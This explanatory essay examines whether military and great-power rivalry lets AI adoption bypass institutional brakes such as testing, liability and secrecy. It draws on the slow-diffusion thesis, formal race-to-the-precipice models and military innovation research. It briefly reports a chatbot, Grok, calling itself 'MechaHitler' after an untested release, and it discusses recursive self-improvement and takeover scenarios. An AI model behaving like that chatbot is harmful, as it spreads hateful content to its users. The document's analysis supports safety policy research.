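# Military and great-power competition as pressures that bypass institutional brakes on AI

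## The slow-diffusion thesis and why it set military AI aside

Developers can release a new artificial intelligence (AI) model to the whole world in a day, but getting it into regular use in a hospital, a bank or a ministry takes longer because of laws, liability for damage, testing rules, purchasing procedures and the caution of professionals. Because of these institutional brakes, some researchers expect AI to change society over decades. Critics answer that the brakes may not slow adoption where states compete for military power. A government that fears losing a war or falling behind a rival has reasons to use AI before it has been fully checked, and it has the money to do so whatever civilian institutions prefer. Much of AI policy depends on who is right. Governments have time to write rules as problems show up if the brakes work, but if armed forces can bypass them, some of the most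 dangerous uses of AI will arrive early and with little outside scrutiny.

### From invention to use

Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote the best-known statement of the slow view, *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They class AI with electricity and the internet as a "normal" technology, so the word does not mean minor. Their claim is about how such a technology takes effect.

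The slow-diffusion thesis divides AI progress into stages, each with its own speed limit. Researchers invent methods, such as the large language model, and companies build applications on them. People and firms then adopt the applications, and adoption spreads through society. This last stage, called diffusion, may require firms to reorganise and legislatures to change the law. A sudden advance in methods therefore does not change the economy equally fast.

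Self-driving cars are their clearest example. The game-playing program AlphaZero taught itself chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed more driving, and that driving produced better data for improving the software. But the process took more than two decades, because safety limited how far each round of driving on real roads could go beyond the last.

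Organisations adopt technology slowly even where no lives are at stake. Factory owners saw little gain from electricity for nearly forty years after Thomas Edison's first central generating station. The gains came once they had redesigned whole factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. Narayanan and Kapoor see early signs of the same lag in AI. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but that use accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) warned against confusing a product's release with its use. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, fewer than 1 per cent of its users used them on a given day. These figures, already old by the standards of the field, show that a lag existed but not how long it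 will last.

The limits are tightest in what the two authors call highly consequential tasks, where an error can ruin or end a life. They had earlier compiled about fifty uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime, insurance risk and child maltreatment. Most used simple statistical techniques that are decades old. Newer methods were rare or absent. Safety was a major reason, because the more complex a model is, the harder it is to foresee in testing how it will fail.

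Epic, a maker of medical-records software, sold hospitals a model meant to warn doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model looked accurate in the company's internal validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and gave physicians many false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, the treatment for sepsis. In historical records that input often revealed the diagnosis, but in practice doctors prescribe antibiotics only after someone suspects sepsis, so the model lacked this clue when a warning would have been useful.

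The example is good evidence that consequential AI is hard to test, but weaker evidence that institutions wait for the tests before adopting it. The outside evaluation that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, published by Andrew Wong and colleagues in 2021, describes the model as already widely implemented. Hospitals had installed it before they learned of its faults.

### The brakes

The thesis depends on several brakes, which work in different ways.

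| Brake | How it slows use | Civilian example |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and approval | Regulators set requirements that a system must meet | US supervision of medical devices; the European Union's AI Act |
| Liability | Whoever deploys a faulty system pays for the harm | Malpractice claims against doctors |
| Audits and licences | Authorities can inspect again and withdraw permission | The self-driving firm Cruise lost its licence and fell behind its rival Waymo |
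| Professional caution | Practitioners keep to methods they can defend | Professional codes in medicine |
| Privacy rules | Organisations cannot freely share data with developers | Patient data in healthcare |
| Organisational change | Firms must redesign work and retrain staff | Factories after electrification |
| Tacit knowledge | Developers must learn unwritten know-how sector by sector | Office routines that nobody has put on paper |

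Governments also have procurement procedures, which are rules on how officials may choose, test and pay for what they buy. These rules matter a great deal for armed forces, though they play only a small part in Narayanan and Kapoor's account.

Several of the brakes work by exposing mistakes. In *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology* (2026), Scott Sullivan, a law professor at the US Military Academy at West Point, points out that a judge notices when a chatbot has invented legal citations, and job applicants sue when a hiring tool discriminates. Sullivan names four such feedback mechanisms: market accountability, exposure to liability, regulatory scrutiny and validation by outsiders. Each depends on somebody outside the organisation being able to see the error and penalise the organisation for it.

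Medicine, a risky field, offers a rough measure of the combined effect. A majority of American doctors told the American Medical Association that they use AI, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the figure includes transcribing dictated notes. About 12 per cent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent the year before.

War or rivalry might remove the legal brakes on AI but leave retraining and reorganisation almost as slow as before. A government can suspend a testing rule or shield a supplier from lawsuits by signing a document, but organisations would still need time to learn how to use the new tools.

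### What Narayanan and Kapoor say about armed forces

Narayanan and Kapoor say very little about military AI. Their essay defines an AI arms race as a situation in which competitors deploy increasingly powerful AI with inadequate oversight and control, and it counts militaries among the possible competitors, alongside companies and national policymakers. But in the next paragraph they write, "We explicitly exclude military AI from our analysis", because the capabilities are classified and the field has "unique dynamics" that need deeper study than the essay could offer. Later they agree that military AI is an area of concern, but still leave it out.

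The thesis therefore does not predict how quickly militaries will adopt AI. Rapid adoption would not refute it, and it gives no reason to expect slow adoption.

"AI as Normal Technology" also discusses races outside the military, and its argument still helps to show what would have to differ in the military case. The paper notes that companies have often raced to the bottom on safety, and it names American steamboats, mines, meatpacking and garment factories as examples. These races happened because firms could push the cost of accidents onto other people, and they ended when regulators pushed the cost back. The paper concludes that AI arms races "are sector specific" and that regulators should deal with them sector by sector. It treats self-driving cars as a hopeful case and social media as an unhappy one, because social media's harms are hard to trace to a product and regulators were slow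 to act.

Narayanan and Kapoor see no straightforward reason to expect a race between countries, because a country that adopts unsafe AI mostly suffers the accidents itself. They contrast nuclear weapons, which states raced to build, with nuclear power, where local fear of accidents produced a backlash that held the industry back. They allow that a government in a great-power conflict could accept accidents at home so that its AI industry wins abroad, but in April 2025 they found no indication of this. American talk of a race with China had concerned invention, meaning the development of models. "We have not seen a corresponding rush to adopt AI haphazardly," they wrote. This observation covered only civilian adoption at that time, and they urged the AI safety community to keep up pressure on policymakers so that it stayed true.

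Both arguments weaken when the competitors are armed forces. No regulator can hold two hostile states responsible for their carelessness. When a weapon selects the wrong target, the people it kills are often foreigners, so the harm often falls outside the country that used it. The paper's comparison also supports this, because the race took place in only one of its two cases, nuclear weapons.

They do not seem to have filled the gap since. They came closest in a May 2025 passage on great-power rivalry in *AGI is not a milestone* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025). There they rejected the idea that the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outperforms people at a wide variety of tasks, would dominate the world. They argued that knowledge of how to build models spreads quickly between countries, so the advantage goes to whichever country puts AI to better use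 across its economy. They judged Chinese companies to be at most six to twelve months behind American ones in models, and China much further behind in digitisation, cloud computing and workforce training. The passage discusses productivity but not armed forces.

In *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor list the essays they consider most important, with entries up to August 2026. The list includes essays on software engineering, legal services, science and elections, but none on military AI. It is a selection, so they may have written a minor piece on military AI that it leaves out. They are expanding the original essay into a book for publication in 2027.

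*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, concedes that slow diffusion is an argument about jobs. Its argument about misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability, since an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". An army fits this division awkwardly because it aims to do harm, as an attacker does, but is also a very large organisation with budgets, training schools and paperwork.

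### Faster use or better models

Rivalry could speed up deployment, the use of AI systems for real tasks. It could also speed up capability growth, the improvement in what the best models can do, whether or not anyone uses them. People often use the word "race" for both. An army that starts using a two-year-old model sooner than a hospital would has sped up deployment but not capability growth. A government that pays for bigger data centres may speed up capability growth with no effect on deployment.

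Narayanan and Kapoor hold that AI's benefits and risks appear when people deploy it, and that its impacts will come gradually even if capabilities keep advancing fast. A military contest that only produced better models would therefore leave most of their argument intact. Rushed deployment would challenge it more. If military pressure put AI into life-and-death work before it had been tested, that would show that safety limits can give way when the stakes are high enough, and raise the question of whether they could also give way in police forces, intelligence agencies and power grids.

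Capability growth could still prove the thesis wrong in another way. In a footnote, the authors acknowledge that they could be completely wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems in a repeating cycle.

They went further in November 2025, in a joint statement with their best-known opponents, the AI Futures Project. That group has published a rebuttal of the thesis, as well as *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes human abilities within a few years. In the statement, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, the two camps agreed that AI is a normal technology until "strong AGI" exists, meaning systems that can do virtually everything people can do, just as well but faster and cheaper. Until then, both expected diffusion to stay fairly gradual. They also agreed that if developers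 built and deployed strong AGI within a decade, things would not be normal at all.

Two other points in the statement bear on military matters. The signatories agreed that current AI should have no autonomous control over critical systems, with nuclear weapons as an extreme case. They also agreed that rapid capability gains made in secret would be dangerous, because secrecy would block oversight and coordination. Secrecy is routine in defence work, but the statement does not discuss military adoption or rivalry between the United States and China. Its agreement on gradual diffusion therefore covers military use no more than the original essay did.

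### What counts as bypassing a brake

A check is bypassed when a system goes into use without it, or after the people responsible for it have lost the power to say no. Speed alone does not show that this has happened. If a testing office finishes in six weeks a review that used to take a year, it still works as a brake as long as it could have refused the system.

Kapoor and Narayanan's criterion for extraordinary government interventions can also help identify when institutional brakes are bypassed, although they devised it for nearly the opposite case, governments that restrict AI companies. In their view, an intervention is extraordinary partly because it avoids the normal processes of government and relies on unilateral authority, such as an emergency declaration or an executive order. Applied to deployment, the criterion would cover a minister who waives a safety test, and also one who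 keeps the test as a formal requirement but dismisses the staff who carry it out. Brakes that act after the event, such as liability, can fail less visibly, because secrecy or legal immunity can keep a case out of court without any change in the law.

Some cases are hard to classify. A legislature that repeals a rule by ordinary vote has removed the brake without bypassing it, though rivalry may well be the reason for the vote. Defence procurement also has lawful shortcuts, such as the experimental deployments under "urgent needs" authorisations that Sullivan mentions. Such a shortcut seems to be a bypass if the test never happens, and a quick passage if the test is shortened but someone can still refuse the system. Telling which occurred requires more than a delivery date, because one has to know who could have stopped the system and whether they still could when it went into use.

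There are three main positions on the question that Narayanan and Kapoor left open, and a person can consistently hold more than one. Sullivan argues that rivalry overrides caution, because military competition rewards early adoption, others suffer the consequences of failure, and secrecy hides mistakes. The reply is that defence establishments are themselves slow and risk-averse. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, counts eight bottlenecks between the US Department of Defense and the rapid AI transformation it has called for. The third position is that the "race" is largely a political argument for removing rules. A commentary in Asia Times gives this suspicion some support, describing how American lawmakers justify massive investments by citing a contest to reach AGI, a goal that nobody can clearly define.

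## The case that rivalry overrides caution

Narayanan and Kapoor took much of their evidence of slow diffusion from hospitals, courts and insurers, which are among the most careful users of technology. The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, disputed this choice of evidence in its mid-2025 reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The reply argues that the pace of adoption depends much more on the most aggressive users than on the cautious ones.

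### The most aggressive adopters

A hospital that wanted a sepsis predictor in the 2010s needed a decision from its medical director, a contract worth millions of dollars, specialists to connect the software, and training for its doctors. These requirements made even bold hospitals fairly careful. A doctor who wants a chatbot's opinion on a treatment plan only has to type in the plan. In one study, 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. In another, the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 per cent in a year. Much of this use bypassed institutions, and some of it broke their rules.

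Surveys with different questions can produce both the figure for doctors and the 12 per cent who, according to Narayanan and Kapoor, asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, even though the two seem hard to reconcile. Neither number measures how often a doctor acted on the answer.

Companies can be as hasty as individuals. The social network X released an untested update to its chatbot, Grok, which started calling itself "MechaHitler". X took Grok down briefly, then restored it, and millions of people kept asking it questions.

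The group's forecast depends mainly on three adopters: AI labs, the government and the military. Labs face little regulation, know the technology better than anyone and already use their newest models. Politicians and their staff matter because they write the rules that slow everyone else. In one survey, 51 per cent of government employees said they used AI daily or several times a week. In *AI 2027*, a fictional American lab automates its research to win "twin arms races" against China and rival American labs.

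The group offered little evidence about the military except that the Pentagon had just signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies. Its scenario didn't have such deals happening until late 2026, so they came sooner than even these forecasters expected. But the contracts show only that the Pentagon wanted AI, not that soldiers used it or that anyone skipped a check.

The argument also needs a reason why one adopter's haste matters to others. If one hospital installs a bad sepsis model, its patients suffer, but the hospital across town can carry on. An army can't ignore a faster enemy. The claim that the boldest adopter sets the pace is therefore most plausible where one side's gain is another's loss. It could also hold where one user can change the world alone, as the group believes a lab with self-improving AI could.

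### Rewards, costs and secrecy

Sullivan's military argument starts from what an organisation gains by adopting AI early. In medicine the gain is small, and a doctor who relies on an unproven tool may be sued, but in war even a slight advantage in speed or precision is valuable. Commanders say that "the enemy gets a vote", meaning that a plan's success also depends on what the other side can do, so they prepare for the worst case. When nobody knows how much AI is worth in combat, the worst case is that it is worth a great deal and the enemy has it first. Armies therefore respond to uncertainty about AI by hurrying to adopt it, while hospitals respond by waiting.

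Military rivalry overrides professional caution about AI. An officer who waits for better evidence may look negligent, whereas a doctor who did the same would look prudent. The Pentagon's strategy memorandum of January 2026 adds to the pressure, because under it exercises that make no meaningful use of AI could lose resources.

Orders like this also suggest that institutional brakes still have some effect. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, quotes Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth calling the acquisition of new weapons technology "unacceptably slow". It also quotes Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the defence-software company Palantir, who blames regulation and bureaucracy for a loss of deterrence against China. Both men want these constraints removed, and they would have little reason to complain if the constraints had already stopped working.

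Sullivan then argues that companies usually pay for their own mistakes, but when a weapons project fails, taxpayers pay and the office that bought the weapon carries on. Wealthy states can therefore back several competing systems at once, as the Pentagon did through its contracts with AI labs. Sullivan thinks no business would accept such losses. This seems too strong, since venture-capital funds also back many projects and expect most of them to fail. But unlike taxpayers, investors can take their money elsewhere after a run of failures.

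The most serious harm falls on civilians near the fighting. The law of armed conflict forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage, but commanders apply this test to each strike separately, and nobody has to add up the harm across strikes. If, hypothetically, the law allowed two civilian deaths for each target of a certain kind, an army could lawfully cause 100 deaths if it found 50 such targets, and 10,000 if its software found 5,000. Sullivan applies this argument to Israel's use of AI in Gaza, where the number of targets rose from 50 a year to 100 a day, and it holds even if every one of those targets was lawful.

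Liability and market accountability, two civilian brakes, fail when the harm comes from many lawful strikes. Liability attaches only to unlawful acts, so nobody is liable for the combined harm. The people harmed are not customers, so they can't take their business elsewhere.

However, some of the harm falls on the institution that takes the risk, rather than on outsiders. Sullivan also cites "Test in Ukraine", a programme in which foreign firms try out weapons at the front. The people at risk there include Ukrainian soldiers, and an army notices when its own soldiers die.

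Secrecy is the last of Sullivan's mechanisms. In combat, even the people involved struggle to tell whether a system has failed. Analysts often can't return to the site of a strike to see who was there. They also tend to see what they expect, and their superiors prefer reports of success. According to military researchers Sullivan cites, misidentification caused about half of incidents of civilian harm between 2007 and 2012.

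Even when outsiders suspect an error, the law can stop them from proving it. Classification keeps the data from independent experts. The state secrets privilege lets the US government withhold evidence from a court, other rules limit lawsuits against the government, and judges tend to defer to the executive on national security. These obstacles block outside validation and regulatory scrutiny, and weaken liability further. They also make Sullivan's argument hard to check. Sullivan acknowledges that the real performance of the Israeli systems is unknown, so the example shows that outsiders can't see the errors, but not how many there were.

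### A model of the race

Sullivan's argument leaves open how much caution a rival would give up, and what that depends on. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, built a simple mathematical model of this choice in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), long before the present wave of AI. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI.

Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus s, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins and builds the AI, and the winner's s is the probability that the AI works. If it works, the winner gets a payoff of 1 and every other team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If it fails, there is a disaster and everyone gets 0. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a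 rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and let the leader be ahead by D. A lead of 0.2 is worth a fifth of what a team would gain in the race by dropping every precaution. Once the leader has chosen its safety s, the follower can do one of two things:

- It can stay behind. The leader's AI works with probability s, so the follower expects (1 − e) × s.
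- It can overtake. To do so it must set its own safety just below s − D. That number is now the probability that its AI works, so the follower expects slightly less than s − D.

Overtaking therefore pays if s − D > (1 − e) × s, which simplifies to s > D/e.

If the leader sets its safety above D/e, the follower cuts its own precautions and wins. If the leader sets its safety below D/e, it wins, as it would at D/e, but makes a disaster more likely. So the leader chooses exactly D/e, or 1 if D/e is greater than 1. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither team can do better by changing only its own choice.

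With a lead of 0.2 the results are as follows.

| Enmity (e) | Leader's safety | Follower must go below this to win | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0, so it cannot | 80% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0% |

In the middle row, a follower that stays behind has an expected payoff of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Overtaking would give it slightly less, so it stays behind.

Armstrong and colleagues also find that the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Their formula for the average risk matches too. If two fully hostile teams draw their capabilities at random between 0 and 0.6, the average lead is 0.2, and the formula gives an 80 per cent chance of disaster.

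The model also shows why rivals may fail to agree on safety. At e = 0.4, the leader expects a payoff of 0.5 and the follower 0.3. If both promised complete safety and kept the promise, the leader would still win and their expected payoffs would rise to 1 and 0.6, so both have a reason to sign. An agreement is hardest to reach at e = 1, where the race is most dangerous, because the follower expects 0 whether the leader is safe or reckless and so gains nothing by signing.

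Small leads matter as much as hostility. The AI Futures Project, in its July 2026 policy scenario *AI 2040*, does not expect the winner of the race to superintelligence to have much of a lead, or to slow down voluntarily to reduce the risk. The formula predicts this when D is close to zero. The group therefore recommends, but does not forecast, a deal between the United States and China, with open research so that each side can check on the other.

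In the same fully hostile race, going from two teams to five raises the average risk from 80 to 90 per cent, because the leader is likely to have a closer rival. With two teams, the risk would fall to 70 per cent if neither knew anyone's capability, including its own, because neither could tell whether cutting corners would decide who won.

In this model, the racers are reckless even though a disaster would destroy their own gains. This makes the result more striking than if selfish armies were endangering only foreigners. Other models distribute the harm differently. In *To regulate or not* (2019), only the player who ignores safety bears the risk.

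Sullivan's point about costs suggests a third arrangement, in which outsiders bear some of the harm and the winner keeps some of its prize. Suppose the model is changed so that a fifth of the value of winning survives a disaster, while a rival minds losing as much as before. With D = 0.2 and e = 0.4, the leader's safety falls from 0.5 to 0.25. Rivalry and shifting harm onto outsiders are separate pressures, and each makes the other worse.

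### What later models change

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the higher score always wins. Real research involves luck, which *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds to a race between two states for a dangerous military technology. A parameter called decisiveness, m, sets how reliably better performance leads to victory. A state that is ahead by 0.2 in performance wins about 55 per cent of the time at m = 1 and about 77 per cent at m = 6. As m grows without limit, the leader's chance of winning approaches 100 per cent and its safety approaches D/e, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

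A race is usually safer when luck plays a larger part in who wins, because cutting corners then only slightly improves a competitor's chances and isn't worth the extra risk. The race is therefore likely to become more dangerous as the route to the goal becomes clearer and luck matters less.

Emery-Xu and colleagues see this pattern in the development of the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb was possible, and the United States greatly increased its spending. The history fits the model on speed and secrecy but less well on safety. The physicists feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and despite the pressure of competition with Germany, they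 calculated before the test that this was improbable, though some were still worried on the day.

Knowledge about rivals has a more complicated effect on competition than the older model suggested. States compete less when they discover that the gap between them is large, and harder when they discover that it is small. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that openness is more dangerous than secrecy only when the race is very decisive.

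Secrecy can also make a state race against a rival that is weaker than it seems. In the late 1950s Soviet leaders exaggerated their stock of long-range missiles, and the US Air Force believed the Soviets were far ahead. By the time the Americans learned the truth in 1961, they had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's four. The case is good evidence that a state responds to what it believes about its rival. It is weaker evidence that racing makes a state neglect safety, because a state can build many missiles without building them carelessly.

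The state that is behind may be the more dangerous one. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, states can wait to use a technology until they understand it better. A laggard that is weak or only moderately hostile waits. A very hostile laggard that is fairly close behind will use an unsafe version anyway, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. In the model, safety research that makes a very risky technology somewhat safer can also tempt states to use it when they would otherwise have left it alone, which cancels some or all of the benefit.

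None of this makes reckless racing inevitable. In the older model, each team chooses once, so nobody can respond to a rival's restraint. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh model competitors who can watch each other and react. Safety knowledge grows at a steady rate, and two firms can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. If the more advanced firm gets too far ahead of what is safe, both firms face a disaster that would end their profits for good.

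Both firms race when that danger is low. When it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the leading firm waits for safety knowledge to catch up. At levels in between, either racing or restraint can last. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm that abandons it can build a lead before its rival notices.

A lack of trust can also keep firms racing. Fudenberg and Koh's earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), examines two firms that would each prefer to stop if the other stopped too. If news of a stop travels slowly, racing forever can become self-enforcing. If each firm thinks it too likely that the other will never stop, whatever happens, both race until disaster.

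Fudenberg and Koh wrote both papers about companies, though they think the results might apply to the United States and China. If so, the results suggest that rivals have a reason to hold each other back from a technology that could destroy them both, but much less reason to do so over errors that mostly kill other people, since those errors pose little risk to the rivals themselves. Sullivan doesn't make this distinction.

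In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to measure how much of the extra risk from racing comes from rivalry and how much from each lab counting only its own share of the danger its speed creates. Gan models three AI labs competing for a commercial prize during the period in which AI goes from automating the engineering of new models to surpassing human scientists in every field. In the model, racing labs get through this period in 18 months, while labs under a common rule take 69. Removing the rivalry first closes more than 90 per cent of the gap in risk between the two cases. Averaged over both orders of removal, rivalry accounts for 65 per cent of the gap, or 44 per cent if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75.

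These figures illustrate the argument but do not test it. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and sets the strength of the rivalry so that the labs race at the speed he assumed. The calculation shows how strong rivalry would have to be to explain such a race. Gan's finding that one lab's restraint achieves much less than a rule for all of them depends less on these numbers. When one lab slows down, its rivals also slow down, but by less.

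### When safety wins battles

Armstrong and colleagues assume that every bit of safety a team chooses puts it at a disadvantage in the race. A soldier might object that this misdescribes weapons. A drone that loses its target or attacks its own side is a bad weapon, and an army that rushes it into service may lose the battle as a result. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) makes a similar point about AI in general. It treats safety as an aspect of performance, and describes trade-offs only between safety and particular qualities such as cost, speed or reasoning ability.

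Biological weapons show how far rivalry can override caution. Emery-Xu and colleagues mention the argument that states have rarely used these weapons because they are quite likely to infect the user. The treaty banning them is weak, so this danger may have restrained states more than the law has. But the danger didn't stop the Soviet Union from developing them, and anthrax from a Soviet weapons laboratory killed people in the city of Sverdlovsk.

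The race model can account for this objection. Let k be the performance lost per unit of safety, after subtracting what reliability adds, so that a team's score is its capability minus k × s. In the original model k is 1. If reliability restores half of the performance lost to precautions, k is 0.5, and the follower has to cut its safety by twice as much to make up the same lead. Repeating the derivation gives the leader a safety level of D/(k × e), again capped at 1.

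For fully hostile rivals and a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety then rises from 0.2 to 0.4. At k = 0.2 it reaches 1, and the race is completely safe. With enmity at 0.4, k = 0.5 is enough for complete safety. If precautions cause no net loss of performance, both sides take all of them, however hostile they are. The race model's alarming results therefore depend heavily on its assumption that more safety means less performance. That assumption is doubtful for many kinds of weapon failure.

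The objection is strongest for faults that show up quickly in an ongoing war. A unit whose drones keep crashing will notice within days and ask for better ones. In peacetime, an army may own an unreliable system for years without knowing it, and a rare failure may never appear in exercises. Good average performance can also hide the problem. The Brennan Center warns that people may become too willing to follow an algorithm's recommendations, in which case they would stop catching the remaining errors.

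The objection also covers only harm that the army itself suffers. The race model treats safety as a single number, but a weapon's safety includes at least how well it works for its owner and how well it spares everyone else. A targeting system that finds enemy positions quickly but accepts many civilian deaths may perform very well by the first measure. Checking each target more carefully would protect civilians but slow the system down. In the model, a larger lead makes the leader more careful only because the leader also suffers from a disaster, so an army that gave no weight to civilian lives would have no reason to accept the delay, whatever its lead.

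Real armies give weight to civilian lives because of law, allies, public opinion and the conscience of officers. But these reasons come from outside the contest, and secrecy and shifting harm onto others weaken several of them. Better accuracy can help civilians by reducing mistaken strikes. But it does not address the problem Sullivan identifies in the law, which is that software that correctly finds many more lawful targets can increase the total number of civilians killed.

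Escalation fits the objection even less well, because a system can raise the risk of a larger war by working exactly as intended. OpenAI gives an example in a paper on international security. Suppose that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast. By 2040 the world would have a century's worth of advances in detecting submarines, before the last of the twelve planned American Columbia-class submarines had gone on its first deployment. Nuclear-armed submarines deter an attack because an enemy can't find and destroy them before they strike back. If sensors could find them, each side would have more reason to fear a first strike and, in a crisis, to launch early, and more reliable sensors would increase that danger.

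Both rivals would suffer in such a war, and in Fudenberg and Koh's models a large shared danger can sustain restraint. But that restraint also depends on each side seeing what the other is doing, and states have strong reasons to hide what they can detect under the sea.

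## The case that armed forces adopt new technology slowly

An army that wants AI has to find the money, buy the system, connect it to its networks, test it and persuade its officers to fight in a new way. The race models leave out these steps, so a competitor that wants to go faster does so. Scholars of military innovation have described many armed forces that failed at one of the steps, including rich ones with dangerous enemies. Their work suggests that rivalry can make a government want AI quickly without making its army able to use it.

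### What it costs to adopt an innovation

Britain's Royal Navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918. The Royal Navy was the best in the world at battleship warfare, so it wanted the carrier's aircraft mainly as spotters for its battleships. The American and Japanese navies had less at stake in battleships and saw that a carrier could serve as a floating airfield with its own striking power. Even after they had shown this, other navies found carrier warfare hard to copy, including the Soviet Union's, which tried for decades and failed.

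The political scientist Michael Horowitz uses this history in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) to explain his adoption-capacity theory, which links the spread of a military innovation to its financial and organisational costs. The financial cost depends on the price of each unit and on whether the technology has commercial uses, because civilian demand pays for development and spreads know-how. The organisational cost depends on how far the innovation disrupts what a force sees as its main task, or lowers the status of the people who run the force, such as fighter pilots in an air force. High financial costs favour rich states, while high organisational costs can hurt the leading power most, because its officers have built their careers on the methods that put it in the lead.

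Training an advanced AI model is expensive because it takes a lot of computing power, but a trained model is software, which an army can copy and run for much less. Companies and universities also do most of the research. Money should therefore not hold back most military uses of AI for long. How much an army has to reorganise varies much more from one use to another, as Horowitz explains in *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power*. Maven is one of the uses that require less reorganisation. It began in 2017 as a project to analyse drone video and is now the US military's main AI targeting and intelligence software.

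| Use of AI | Related civilian technology | Disruption to the force | Likely speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding objects in drone video, Maven's original task | Image recognition | Low: no powerful group loses its role | Fast |
| Helping commanders to run a complex battle | Little | High: new specialities, training and promotion rules | Slow |
| Replacing some crewed fighters with drone swarms | Swarm software from companies and universities | Very high: pilots lose their central place | Slow |

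Adoption capacity is hard to measure in advance. Horowitz admits that arguments about military culture risk being circular, since we may learn that a force could adopt a technology only by watching it do so. In a related complaint about his work on terrorist groups, critics writing in H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for international security scholars, thought a group's size was a better sign of rigidity than its age, which he had used. The Pentagon is both old and very large, so it would probably rate as rigid on either measure, but we couldn't use either to predict whether adoption would be delayed by two years or twenty.

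### Who makes a service change

Horowitz's theory sorts innovations into easy and hard ones. Two other political scientists, Barry Posen and Stephen Rosen, disagreed about who gets a reluctant service to accept a hard one. According to Small Wars Journal's *Contemporary American Military Innovation*, Posen argues that civilian leaders push the armed forces to innovate when the balance of power shifts against their country. They get help from mavericks, officers willing to break with their own service.

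In *Winning the Next War*, Rosen (1994) puts more weight on competition among officers. Another article in Small Wars Journal gives his two conditions for a major change. Senior officers must offer a new idea of how their service will fight, and they must create a path to promotion for younger officers who take it up. A civilian minister can order a weapon much faster than a service can produce a generation of commanders who believe in it.

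Posen's account gives more support than Rosen's to the view that rivalry overrides caution. The United States has a powerful rival in China and a defence secretary who demands AI, and if Posen is right, that pressure may be enough to override caution. On Rosen's account, orders and contracts are weak evidence that the services are adopting AI. Stronger evidence would be officers who specialise in AI becoming generals and admirals. American officers usually take more than twenty years to reach those ranks, so someone who joined in 2026 would be unlikely to do so before the late 2040s. Horowitz agrees with Rosen on this point, and expects even partly autonomous systems for managing battles to require new specialities and changes in whom the services recruit and promote.

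Both accounts could be right about different uses of AI. Civilian leaders can put a chatbot on every desk in the Pentagon within months without first changing anyone's career, but they would find it harder to make an air force reorganise around drones.

Neither scholar thought armies never change. Rosen argued that they are not doomed to "fight the last war", although The Strategy Bridge's *The New Testament of Strategic Innovation* also quotes his remark that military organisations "are designed not to change". A bureaucracy exists to do known tasks the same way every time, which is sensible when those tasks include handling explosives.

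Rivalry can push a force away from the better technology. Horowitz cites Theo Farrell's research on the Irish Army after independence as evidence that armed forces copy the outward form of stronger forces even when that form doesn't suit them. An air force that compares its fleet with a rival's crewed fighters may keep buying crewed fighters when cheap drones would serve it better.

### How a purchase comes to take twelve years

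The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, reported in *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) that major American weapons programmes are now expected to take more than 12 years to deliver a first usable capability. The delay builds up in stages.

Officials first set requirements for what a system must do, and the programme fixes its cost, schedule and performance at the outset. Leading companies that GAO studied reconsider these at least every six months. A programme that fixed its requirements in 2014 and took 12 years would deliver in 2026, and its planners could not have asked for a large language model, because none existed then. In November 2025 the Pentagon ordered its central system for setting requirements abolished, but GAO judged it too soon to see results.

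The Pentagon has to secure money years ahead, before it knows whether a design will work. An office that wins funding then has a reason to commit it quickly, in case another programme takes it.

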